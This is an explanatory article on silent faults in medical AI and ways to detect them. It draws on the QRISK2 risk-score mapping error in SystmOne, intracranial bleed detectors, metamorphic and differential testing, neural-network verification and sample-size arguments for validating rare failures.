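# Finding silent faults in medical AI, and how far one AI can check another

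## What a silent fault in medical AI is

Medical AI is software that uses models fitted to past cases to help clinicians diagnose, predict or treat disease. Like all software, it has defects, and some are silent, meaning they produce wrong answers that look just like right ones. A user can see that a program has crashed and knows to stop relying on it. But if the program marks a brain scan as clear when the patient has a bleed, the screen looks the same as it does for a healthy patient, and the doctor may learn of the mistake days later or never. Silent faults are hard to find before release because no test covers every patient, and hard to find afterwards because a hospital rarely knows the correct answer when the software gives its own. One way to catch them may be to have a second AI model check the first, but how well that can work depends on the kind of fault and how it reaches the patient.

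Medical AI includes several kinds of product. Image readers look for disease in scans. Risk scores use facts about a patient to estimate the probability of a future event, such as a stroke. Surgical guidance systems help a surgeon navigate or recognise what is on the video feed, and language models answer clinical questions and summarise records. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. As of June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device built on generative AI, which includes language models, so those tools reach clinicians in the United States without FDA review.

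### Faults, failures and silence

A *fault* is a defect in code, data handling or learned behaviour that can produce a wrong output. A *failure* is a wrong output that the system delivers in use. A fault causes a failure only when some input or condition triggers it. Suppose a program misreads the pixel scale of one manufacturer's scanners. It measures tumours correctly for years in a hospital that has none of these scanners. During that time the fault is *latent*, meaning that it is present but its trigger has not occurred, or has occurred without anyone noticing. Then the hospital buys one of the scanners, and every measurement from it is wrong. Each wrong measurement is a *silent failure* if it arrives with no crash, error message or sign of low confidence. A *silent fault* is a fault whose failures are silent.

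Much of this vocabulary comes from the engineering of dependable computers. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, set out the standard terms in 2004. It adds a stage between fault and failure called an error, which is an incorrect internal state that may never reach the output, because the program may overwrite the bad value or never need it. Its use of "silent failure" can confuse readers of the medical literature, because it means that a system delivers nothing. The paper calls a wrong answer without a warning an "unsignaled failure". It also points out that a warning mechanism can itself fail, by raising a false alarm or missing a real loss of function. The same is true of a second model used as a checker.

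In writing on medical AI, a "silent" fault is a wrong answer given without a warning. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to cancer segmentation models, which outline tumours on scans. An outline can be anatomically plausible and still wrong, which may lead to a missed tumour or an unnecessary biopsy. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of conversations with AI systems in general, describes a similar fault in language models called a "confidence trap", in which the system gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. Newer models in that study made substantially fewer errors, but the great majority of their remaining errors were still invisible.

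Nobody has a full count of silent failures, because a failure can be counted only after someone notices it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one AI agent system in daily operation, states that its data include only failures discovered by the time the study ended. Every case in the medical literature was likewise discovered before it was reported.

### Telling a right answer from a wrong one

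Judging an output wrong requires a correct answer to compare it with. *Ground truth* is that answer, or the best available reference for it. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Kale, Hogg and colleagues, 2024) notes that in trials of medical AI it is often a biopsy result or a clinician's opinion. Older texts use the term "gold standard". *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that authors increasingly prefer "reference standard" because the validity of gold standards is sometimes doubtful.

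Comparing the results of a yes-or-no test with a reference sorts them into four cells. The counts below come from *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, which used 2,960 head CT scans to test software that looks for bleeding inside the skull.

| | Bleed present | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reported a bleed | 294 | 101 | 395 |
| Software reported no bleed | 20 | 2,545 | 2,565 |
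| Total | 314 | 2,646 | 2,960 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the test finds, here 294 of 314, or 93.6%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, here 2,545 of 2,646, or 96.2%. *Prevalence* is how common the condition is in the group tested, here 314 of 2,960, or 10.6%.

Prevalence changes what a positive result means. In this group, 294 of the 395 alarms were real, about 74%. If the same software ran with the same sensitivity and specificity in a group where only 1% of patients had a bleed, about one alarm in five would be real. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that sensitivity and specificity are usually treated as stable properties of a test, while the meaning of a positive or negative result shifts with prevalence. But that stability is an assumption, and it can fail. *Real-World Integration of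 an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports that a different bleed detector, RAPID ICH, had a sensitivity of 87.3% and a specificity of 74% on consecutive emergency patients, both below the figures in the product's FDA clearances.

The silent failures in the table are the 20 missed bleeds. On the screen they look the same as the 2,545 correct negatives, and a reviewer who picked "no bleed" scans at random would have to read about 128 of them for each miss. There may be more than 20 misses, because the study used the reviewed radiology reports as ground truth. A bleed that both the radiologists and the software missed would be counted among the 2,545 correct negatives.

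### From fault to harm

For a fault to hurt a patient, something has to trigger it, the system has to deliver a wrong output, and a clinician has to act on that output or fail to act because of it. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a similar path in five stages, from an "upstream vulnerability" to "downstream harm", and proposes a control at each.

Developers can prevent harm by finding and removing the fault before release. If they miss it, limits on use can keep it from being triggered. For example, the software can decline scans from any type of machine it hasn't been validated on. A hospital can also run a silent trial, in which the model runs on live patients but clinicians cannot see its predictions, so wrong outputs do no damage. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts kidney obstruction in infants. The model's AUC, the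 probability that it ranks a random affected patient above a random unaffected one, fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The team traced the fall to changes in the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format. After corrections, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91, and no clinician had acted on the bad predictions.

Once clinicians see the output, the next safeguard is their own judgment, which is weak against errors that look normal. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the AI's advice did not significantly reduce this effect.

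Still, many wrong outputs never reach the patient's record. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. The clinic staff, or the workflow around them, therefore stopped many of the harmful recommendations, but fewer than half. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events that the investigators attributed to the tool. That is reassuring about average short-term outcomes, but it does not make the 67 recommendations harmless, and two weeks is a short time in which to see the effects of an error such as a missed cancer.

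Tracing harm back to a fault is even harder. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events in reports to the FDA on 36 AI devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Someone has to notice an event to report it, so silent failures are the most likely to go unreported. FDA device reports are also not meant to determine causes, so even a report of serious injury may not establish what caused it. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* covered lawsuits by two stroke victims who allege that the AI in a surgical navigation system, TruDi, contributed to their injuries. The system's owner, Integra LifeSciences, replied that the FDA reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when an adverse event occurred. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

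### Three places where a fault can sit

Some faults are in the ordinary code around the model, which loads files, does arithmetic, shows results and sends them to the right patient's record. Any software can have these bugs, and a programmer who finds one can usually point to the line. They matter in AI products too. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers recalled 43. Of the recalled devices, 11 had problems with how the software operated and 10 had problems with its output, although the most frequent category was use in ways the manufacturer did not expect, with 12 devices.

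Other faults are in the data pipeline, the steps that collect a patient's information, convert it and pass it to the model. A unit conversion can be wrong, or an image can arrive in a new format, as in the infant kidney trial. The model then works normally, but its input describes the patient incorrectly.

The last place a fault can lie is in the behaviour the model has learned. Most of RAPID ICH's 203 false alarms had recognisable causes. The software had apparently mistaken a thickened membrane around the brain for blood in 71 scans and harmless calcium deposits for blood in 58, and another 24 involved tumours or the after-effects of surgery. The confusion came from training, not from a rule a programmer wrote, so there is no line of code to correct. A good average score can also hide learned faults. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*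 cites chest X-ray models that had learned features peculiar to particular hospitals instead of signs of disease, and so did poorly elsewhere.

Faults can look alike to the user but need different remedies. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives three examples from language models that can all appear to the user as "the model was wrong": invented legal citations, an out-of-date regulation from a stale document index, and a gradual shift in a model's outputs.

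Learned behaviour can also make a model complex and opaque. A model is complex when its output depends on so many interacting parts that nobody can predict it by examining each part separately. It is opaque when its structure does not show people the reasons for an output in a form they can check. The segmentation networks that Ma and colleagues studied are both. To examine them, the team trained another tool that splits a network's internal activity into a dictionary of "concepts", which can have 1,000 to 10,000 entries. Some concepts matched anatomy, such as a particular zone of the prostate, and two radiologists agreed with the labels they were shown. But some of the concepts that best predicted a failure had no meaning that a person could interpret.

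### QRISK2 and the SystmOne record system

Silent faults can occur even in models that anyone can read, as happened in one of the largest known cases in medical software.

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. *Predicting cardiovascular risk in England and Wales* (2008) presented it, using the records of 531 general practices. Its formula is published and can be inspected. The open-source version in Black Pear Software's *QRisk2-2014* (2014) takes 15 named inputs, including age, blood pressure, body mass index, smoking and yes-or-no entries for conditions such as atrial fibrillation, kidney disease and diabetes. British general practitioners (GPs) use the score to decide which patients to offer statins, which lower cholesterol.

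The software company TPP built a QRISK2 calculator into SystmOne, its patient record system, which about 2,600 practices used. A GP could type in the patient's details or let SystmOne fill them in from the record. Medical records store diagnoses as codes, and QRISK2 used the Read 2 coding scheme while SystmOne used CTV3, so filling in the details automatically required translating between the two. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that the tool lacked some clinical codes even before it was integrated into SystmOne, and that mistakes in mapping one scheme to the other made the problem worse.

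TPP's explanation did not name the codes, but an error of this kind can easily go unnoticed. If the mapping missed one of the codes for atrial fibrillation, for example, the entry for that condition would stay at zero, which is a valid value meaning "no". The formula would then compute a correct score for someone slightly healthier than the patient, and the result would look like an ordinary percentage.

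David Geddes wrote in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to practices, that TPP identified the errors in April 2016 and that scores since 2009 might be inaccurate. The errors arose when the software filled in the form automatically, or when practices used stored scores to search for patients at risk. GPs who cleared the form and entered everything by hand got correct scores, as did those who used the online version. The fault may have come to light a little before April. GP leaders told the trade paper Pulse, for its article *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months while the tool stayed in use. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), then directed TPP to switch it off.

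TPP put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000, or roughly 100 per practice. Some scores were too high and others too low. By 9 June 2016 the MHRA (2016) had reported that the problem was fixed and judged the overall risk to the affected patients to be low. Geddes makes the reason fairly clear, reporting that the average gap between old and new scores in tests was relatively small. A small gap matters mainly to someone near a treatment threshold. Guidance at the time recommended offering statins above a ten-year risk of 10% if lifestyle changes did not help (until 2014 the threshold was 20%), so a move from 9% to 11% could change a patient's treatment, while a move from 3% to 5% would not. Grant Ingrams, a GP leader, told Pulse that a high-risk patient who had not been identified might since have had a stroke, and that a low-risk patient might have suffered side effects from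 a drug they did not need.

"Low overall risk" therefore describes the whole group, and a few people in it could still have been harmed. Practices also could not work out exactly what each patient's score should have been. The recalculated scores used current data, so a difference could reflect the old error or the years that had passed. The problem was worse for patients who had been taking statins, because the drug had lowered the cholesterol reading used in the formula. NHS England's clinical directors advised telling these patients that nobody knew what their correct untreated score would be, and letting them choose between staying on the drug and trying a period without it.

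Having a readable model did not prevent any of this. Someone could have checked every coefficient in QRISK2 and found nothing wrong, because the fault was in the pipeline that fed it. ClinRisk, the company behind the formula, had foreseen something similar. In the licence text that Black Pear Software reproduces, ClinRisk warns of people "getting the inputs wrong" and asks users to check that their copy gives the same results as the original code. That comparison exposes a mapping error only if it starts from the patient record, not from inputs already translated. Reading a model helps people check how it turns inputs into outputs, but not whether the inputs describe the patient. Opaque image readers and language models depend on the same kind of pipeline.

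## Verification: testing a model that has no complete specification

Verification checks whether a system was built to its specification, which states what output the system should give for each input. A tester also needs a *test oracle*, a way to judge whether a particular output is right or wrong. For a program that converts pounds to kilograms, the specification is one line of arithmetic and a pocket calculator can serve as the oracle. For software that checks head CT scans for bleeding, nobody can write a complete specification, and the oracle is often an expert who has to read every scan.

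Developers train a model to find bleeds because they cannot write down rules for finding them. They can write "report a bleed whenever there is one", but that rule does not define which patterns of pixels count as a bleed. The labelled scans used in training are only a partial specification, because they give the right output for those scans and no others. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that many of the properties people want from machine learning systems are hard to specify formally. Even the goal can be vague. *Development and Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Detection of Critical Findings* (2018) presents a detector for five types of bleeding inside the skull, and points out that the report on an earlier detector did not mention which types it covered. If the earlier detector missed a thin bleed on the brain's surface, a tester could not tell whether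 the detector was faulty or the case lay outside its purpose.

The difficulty of judging outputs, known as the *test-oracle problem*, also affects software with written rules. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) studied GURI, a program that executes medical rules. The researchers could easily generate random test inputs but had no automatic way to tell whether a rule should pass, fail, give a warning or not apply.

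### What a tester can still check exactly

Much of the software around a model does have a specification. For example, a CT scanner stores each pixel as a whole number. The software multiplies that number by a slope and adds an intercept, both given in the image file, to get a density on the Hounsfield scale, where water is 0 and air is about −1,000. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1,024, a stored value of 1,084 becomes 60, which is typical of fresh blood. A tester can work out the right answer for any stored value, and so can check this step completely.

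| Part of the product | What the specification can state | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion | Density = stored value × slope + intercept | Work out the answer by hand |
| Image orientation | The patient's left is always on the same side | Load a scan with a marker on a known side |
| Code mapping | Each diagnosis code sets the correct input | Go through the codes one by one |
| Preprocessing | Training and hospital software turn a file into the same numbers | Run both on the same file |
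| Version control | The hospital runs the model file that passed the tests | Compare the files' digital fingerprints |
| Recognising bleeds | "Report every bleed" | No rule decides it, so each scan needs a reference answer |

The checks in the first five rows are worth the effort because a model will usually produce an answer even from bad input. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) lists missing values and default placeholders among the input problems that can cause confident but wrong predictions. The QRISK2 fault was in the code mapping, and a check of this kind could have found it before it affected any patient.

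### What the medical software standards require

IEC 62304, one of two international standards that shape how companies do this work, covers the development and maintenance of medical device software. It sorts software into three safety classes by the worst harm a failure could contribute to: no injury, non-serious injury, or serious injury or death. Manufacturers must write unambiguous, testable requirements, test the software against them, control versions, and record how they resolve problems.

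A company that makes a bleed detector can meet these demands by, for example, writing "sensitivity of at least 90% on this set of scans" as a requirement and testing it. But that requirement describes an average over a sample, so software that meets it may still miss any given bleed. IEC 62304 also does not cover validation of the finished device.

ISO 14971, the standard for risk management, requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be, reduce the risks that are too high, and verify that each safeguard is in place and works. They must also keep collecting information after the product is on sale. None of this needs a complete specification of the model, because manufacturers can list "the software misses a bleed" as a hazard whatever the cause. But they still need a basis for estimating likelihood and a test that shows a safeguard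 works.

IEC 62304's rules for assigning safety classes avoid part of that difficulty. Under the original 2006 text, manufacturers must assume a 100% probability that the software fails "to behave as specified". This assumption is cautious, but it depends on a specification that separates failure from normal behaviour, and a model that misses an unusual bleed may be running exactly as its developers built it.

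The standard also covers components from outside the company, which it calls "software of unknown provenance". For the two riskier classes, manufacturers have to check the supplier's published list of known bugs for anything dangerous, but this check misses bugs that nobody has noticed.

### Bugs that raise no error

Most medical AI runs on shared libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which do the arithmetic for training and running models. These libraries also have silent bugs. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) examined 1,168 reported problems with TensorFlow and documented 77 reproducible silent bugs.

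Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, built a tool that uses a language model to find patterns in old bug reports and write tests for similar functions. One report described PyTorch functions that unexpectedly changed a global setting, such as whether the library tracks gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust a model. Code that ran afterwards could behave differently, with no error message. The tool found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch that nobody had reported, so a manufacturer that checked PyTorch's bug list would not have found them. Of these bugs, 74% had been there for more than three years.

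Bugs in training code can be especially hard to notice because training often still makes progress when the gradients are slightly wrong. The result can be a worse model rather than an obviously broken one. *Evaluation Blindness* describes such a bug in TRL, a widely used library for training language models by reinforcement learning. One line averaged a ratio over the whole sequence when it should have kept a separate ratio for each token (a word or part of a word), so the gradients were wrong throughout the affected runs. But the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, fell as usual, and the models appeared to improve. A contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with the specification for another model, DeepSeek-V3.

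Zhang and colleagues sort silent bugs into nine types and find that eight have no general oracle, meaning no single check that works for every function. Testers have several ways to look for faults without one.

### Differential testing

In differential testing, a tester gives the same input to two implementations that should do the same job, and investigates any difference. Suppose a company trains its bleed detector in PyTorch and then converts it to a faster format for hospital computers. The tester can run 1,000 scans through both versions without labeling them. If the original gives one scan a bleed score of 0.91 and the converted version gives it 0.34, at least one of them is wrong. The tester then compares the intermediate results in order: the densities, the resized image, and the output of each layer of the network. The first mismatch shows where the fault is.

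The tester has to decide how large a difference matters. A strict comparison raises false alarms because two computers may round numbers differently and some programs use random numbers, but a loose comparison can miss a real fault.

Passing shows only that the two versions agree on those 1,000 scans, to within the chosen tolerance. Both can still be wrong, because if the original model misses thin bleeds, a perfect conversion misses them too. The common practice of comparing a library's results on two kinds of processor, a CPU and a GPU, has the same weakness. According to Zhang and colleagues, that comparison could not detect 96% of the silent PyTorch bugs they found. Comparing against a version written from scratch by another team is a stronger test, though programmers who work separately sometimes make the same mistakes.

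### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing needs only one implementation. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces it to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu. The tester may not know the right output for an input, but often knows how changing the input should affect the output. A rule that describes this expected effect is called a *metamorphic relation*. For example, a program that squares numbers should give the same answer for 7 and −7, and a tester can check this without knowing that the answer is 49.

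For the bleed detector, the tester starts with any scan and records the output. The next step is to change the scan in a way that has a known effect, run the detector again and compare:

- If the tester shifts the whole image by a few pixels, the answer should stay the same.
- If the tester mirrors the image, the detector should still report a bleed, but on the opposite side.
- If the tester adds a realistic artificial bleed, the bleed score should not fall.

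The same relation can be tested on any number of scans, so a hospital could run thousands of these tests on its own images without a radiologist. A detector that passes has followed the relation on the scans tested, but its answers could still be badly wrong. A broken detector that reports "no bleed" for every patient would always pass the shift test. If its score never changed, it would also pass the artificial-bleed test, unless the tester required the score to rise.

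A failed test can mislead as well, because the relation may not hold for that case. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, using 36 relations for tasks such as answering questions. On average, 18% failed. The researchers examined 937 of the failures by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults. In some of the others, changing the input had altered its meaning, or both answers were acceptable.

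### Rewording and reordering a clinical case

This problem is serious in medicine, where a small change of wording can describe a different patient. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, warn that common measures of text similarity may give a high score to "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain". They had a language model reword each of 200 medical questions in ten ways, such as expanding abbreviations, using everyday words or changing the sentence order. To guard against changes in meaning, other models then tested whether each version and the original implied each other, and a clinician reviewed the results. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,761 passed these checks.

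The team used these to test 16 small open models and measured how often a rewording changed a model's answer. If 2 of 9 rewordings change the answer to a question, that question scores 2/9, or 22%. This score can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. Medical training did not consistently make the models more stable. Changes in a model's confidence were only weakly related to changes in its answers, so a user could not rely on confidence to spot unstable answers.

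*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and physicians decided whether a patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician in person, or needed a test or referral. The team changed or removed the patient's gender after excluding cases where it might matter medically, and rewrote some cases in a more colourful or more anxious tone. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians on the original case.

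On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. When the tone became more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 15.9. Some of this could reflect real changes to the cases, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. GPT-4o then lost 3.6 points on average across all the kinds of rewording, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2.

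The physicians' accuracy barely changed in this second analysis, but that is weak evidence that physicians are steadier, because the researchers had selected the cases on which physicians were steady. The drop in the models' accuracy is more informative. All five models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better or worse. A steady model can still be inaccurate, though, and that should hold for any generation. MedGemma-27B was among the steadiest models and also had the lowest accuracy on the original cases.

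Changing the order of the facts can also affect a model's answers. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) moved blocks of sentences in notes on children with suspected appendicitis, and several language models became less accurate. A system that combined a language model with a conventional prediction model was less affected. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) added repeated, irrelevant or paraphrased text to diagnostic cases and counted how often the final diagnosis changed. Software built around the language models reduced these changes by 74% to 96%. Both results suggest that developers can fix some of this instability without a better language model.

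### Formal robustness proofs

Every test described so far covers the particular inputs that a tester tried. A formal proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines the task as showing that a property holds for every input in a chosen region. The property that researchers study most is *local robustness*. Take one input, x₀, which the network classifies correctly. The network is locally robust there if it gives the same answer for every input x within a small distance ε:

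‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

For the bleed detector, x₀ would be one scan with a bleed, and the region would contain every version of that scan in which no pixel changes by more than, say, two shades of grey. A verifier, the program that looks for the proof, can work as follows:

1. It replaces each pixel's value with a range, such as 0.5 to 0.6.
2. It calculates the range of possible results at each layer of the network. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.5 and 0.6 and b between 0.2 and 0.3, its result must lie between 0.7 and 1.0.
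3. It checks the range of the final score. If the detector reports a bleed above 0.5 and the score must lie between 0.7 and 1.0, the answer cannot change anywhere in the region, and the proof is complete.
4. If the range extends below 0.5, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones. The verifier then splits the region into smaller parts and tries again, until it finds a proof, finds an input that changes the answer, or runs out of time.

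These tools now work quite well on small networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 main-track problems, either with a proof or with a counterexample. But verifiers have bugs too, and eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample.

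Verifiers also cannot prove much about many networks, because the networks are not robust enough. One network in the competition, trained to be robust, classified 83.5% of a set of small photographs correctly. A verifier could prove that the answer was correct and stable for only 66.0%, and for another 6.6% it reached no result within 1,000 seconds. Each photograph contains 3,072 numbers, while a head CT scan usually contains several million.

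Medical models are often too large or complex for exact proofs. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) found exact methods impractical for networks that outline the lungs on X-rays, so they used random sampling to get a probabilistic guarantee instead. Their tool does not yet handle attention, the mechanism at the centre of modern language models. Some other tools do, but only in very small models. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe image models with attention that their designers cut down to two or three layers because larger ones were hard to verify.

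The competition does include a medical text problem that shows how much a proof can leave out. A language model turns each sentence and its rewordings into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier then tries to prove that a second network, with only about 4,000 adjustable values, classifies everything in the region around those lists the same way. The proof does not cover the much larger language model, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the region.

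Even a valid proof may not apply to the software a hospital runs. Proofs usually treat the network as exact mathematics, but computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the order of the calculations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes networks built to detect these details and change their behaviour in response. They fooled every verifier the team tested. An ordinary medical model would not contain such a trap, so the practical danger is probably small, but the proof does not rule it out.

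The greater limitation is that a detector can be locally robust and still wrong. If it misses a bleed on a particular scan x₀, a verifier may be able to prove that it also misses the bleed on every nearly identical scan. The proof shows only that the detector's answer is stable, so someone still has to supply the correct answer for x₀. The proof also doesn't cover the next patient, whose scan will differ from x₀ by far more than two shades of grey.

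## Validation: how many cases it takes to find a rare fault

Validation checks whether a system does what its users and patients need in the setting where they will use it. For a bleed detector, the usual method is to run it on scans that have reference answers and count the mistakes. This works without a complete specification, but it can miss a rare fault because the sample may not include any patients the fault affects.

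### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer for a fraction p of patients, and a tester runs it on n patients picked at random. The model has a probability of 1 − p of being right about each patient, so if the cases are independent, the probability that it is right about all n is (1 − p)ⁿ.

Now suppose the model makes no mistakes on the n patients. A high p would make that result unlikely, so the tester can reject every value of p that gives it a probability below 5%. The largest value left satisfies

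(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no mistakes in 300 cases can be 95% confident that the model's failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 cases without a mistake.

Only cases where the failure could have happened count towards n. A detector can miss a bleed only in a patient who has one, so if 300 of 3,000 scans show bleeds and the detector finds them all, the bound on its miss rate is 1%. If only 1% of scans show a bleed, a tester needs about 30,000 scans to get 300 with bleeds.

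Medical datasets often break the assumption of independence. *The silent trial*, the infant kidney study, treated 523 ultrasounds from 150 patients as separate samples, even when they were repeat scans of the same child. If the model had made no mistakes on them, the rule would have given a bound of 0.6% with n = 523 and 2% with n = 150. The second figure is safer because if a child's anatomy causes an error in one scan, it may well cause errors in the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives conservative bounds for tests that may be correlated, using nuclear plant protection and self-driving vehicles as examples.

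A tester needs more cases when the model makes some mistakes, as most do. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the margin of error on a small measured failure rate p̂ as z√(p̂/n), where n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Suppose the target is at most 1 failure in 2,000 and the model's true rate is half that, 1 in 4,000. The tester then needs about 15,400 cases to make the margin of error no larger than the gap between the two rates.

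### A fault that affects 1 patient in 2,000

Suppose a bleed detector is always wrong when the patient has a certain metal implant, and 1 patient in 2,000 has one. The probability that 1,000 randomly chosen patients include nobody with the implant is (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%.

| Patients in the test set | Affected patients expected | Chance of including none |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.15 | 86% |
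| 1,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 3,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 6,000 | 3 | 5% |

A company that validates the detector on 1,000 patients will therefore probably not see the fault. It needs about 6,000 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one who is affected.

Even then, the company may not notice. If the detector is right for 95% of other patients, it makes about 300 ordinary mistakes in a set of 6,000, and the implant adds about three more. Accuracy falls from 95% to 94.95%. The standard error is about 0.28 percentage points, more than five times as large as that drop. Someone who looked through all the errors might spot the same implant in three of them, but nobody would have a reason to look based on the accuracy figure.

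A tester who already suspects the implant needs far fewer scans. Ten scans of people who have it would be enough to expose a fault that occurs every time. Testers need large random samples to find the faults that nobody has thought of.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that no practical amount of testing can show that software is as reliable as an aircraft's flight controls need to be. Both worked at NASA. Their argument runs as follows:

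1. Life-critical systems must almost never fail. The usual requirement is a failure probability of between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours.
2. Software does not wear out, but it receives an unpredictable stream of inputs, some of which trigger faults. If every input has the same small probability of causing a failure, testers can treat failures as random events and estimate their rate.
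3. Testers who cannot use the software's internal structure have to run it and wait. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in ten hours, the average wait for one failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once cuts this to 114 years.
4. Fixing bugs and projecting the improvement forward does not save enough time. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input was down to 0.0008 once testers had removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.
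5. Engineers can run several separately written versions and let them vote. The calculated failure rate is then tiny, but only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that would again take an impractical amount of testing.

Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a less demanding target or give up on measuring reliability by experiment.

The first premise is false for most medical AI. The bleed detector in the 2,960-scan study missed 6.4% of bleeds. A failure rate of 1 in 2,000 would be much better, and a company can test for it with several thousand cases.

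Butler and Finelli also allow an exception to the third premise, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If each test takes 0.1 seconds, the expected wait falls from 1.1 million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second to 1.3 years for one that handles one a day. A bleed detector is much closer to the slow end, and it can process years of archived scans in far less time than the hospital took to collect them.

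However, they point out that someone must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. In medicine, this can be the main cost. At five minutes of expert time per scan, 6,000 scans take 500 hours, which a company can afford. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million scans would take 3 million scans without a failure, or 250,000 hours of reading. The argument therefore still applies to claims that a medical AI almost never makes a particular dangerous mistake. A hospital might want that assurance before letting software clear scans that no radiologist will read.

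The tolerable rate also depends on how many people use the software. A fault that affects 1 patient in 2,000 may show up only a few times a year in one hospital, but a product that reads a million scans a year would get 500 of them wrong.

The second premise, that the failure probability is constant, is less secure in medicine because hospitals replace scanners and their patients change. A good result on last year's scans therefore supports a bound on the failure probability only for patients and equipment like last year's. Butler and Finelli, who assume a constant probability, note that a changing one would need even more testing.

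### How an average hides a failing subgroup

In the implant example, all the extra failures fall on one kind of patient. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) showed that this happens in real models. The paper uses the term *hidden stratification* for data that contain unlabelled groups. A model can do badly in one of these groups while its average performance stays high.

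One of their models detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays, with an overall AUC of 0.87. Doctors commonly treat the condition by putting a tube in the chest to drain the air, and 80% of the pneumothorax X-rays in the test set showed such a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model had apparently learned to recognise the treatment as well as the disease, so it was worse at finding untreated cases, which are the dangerous ones.

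Another model found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Just 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so the lower figure is based on about four misses.

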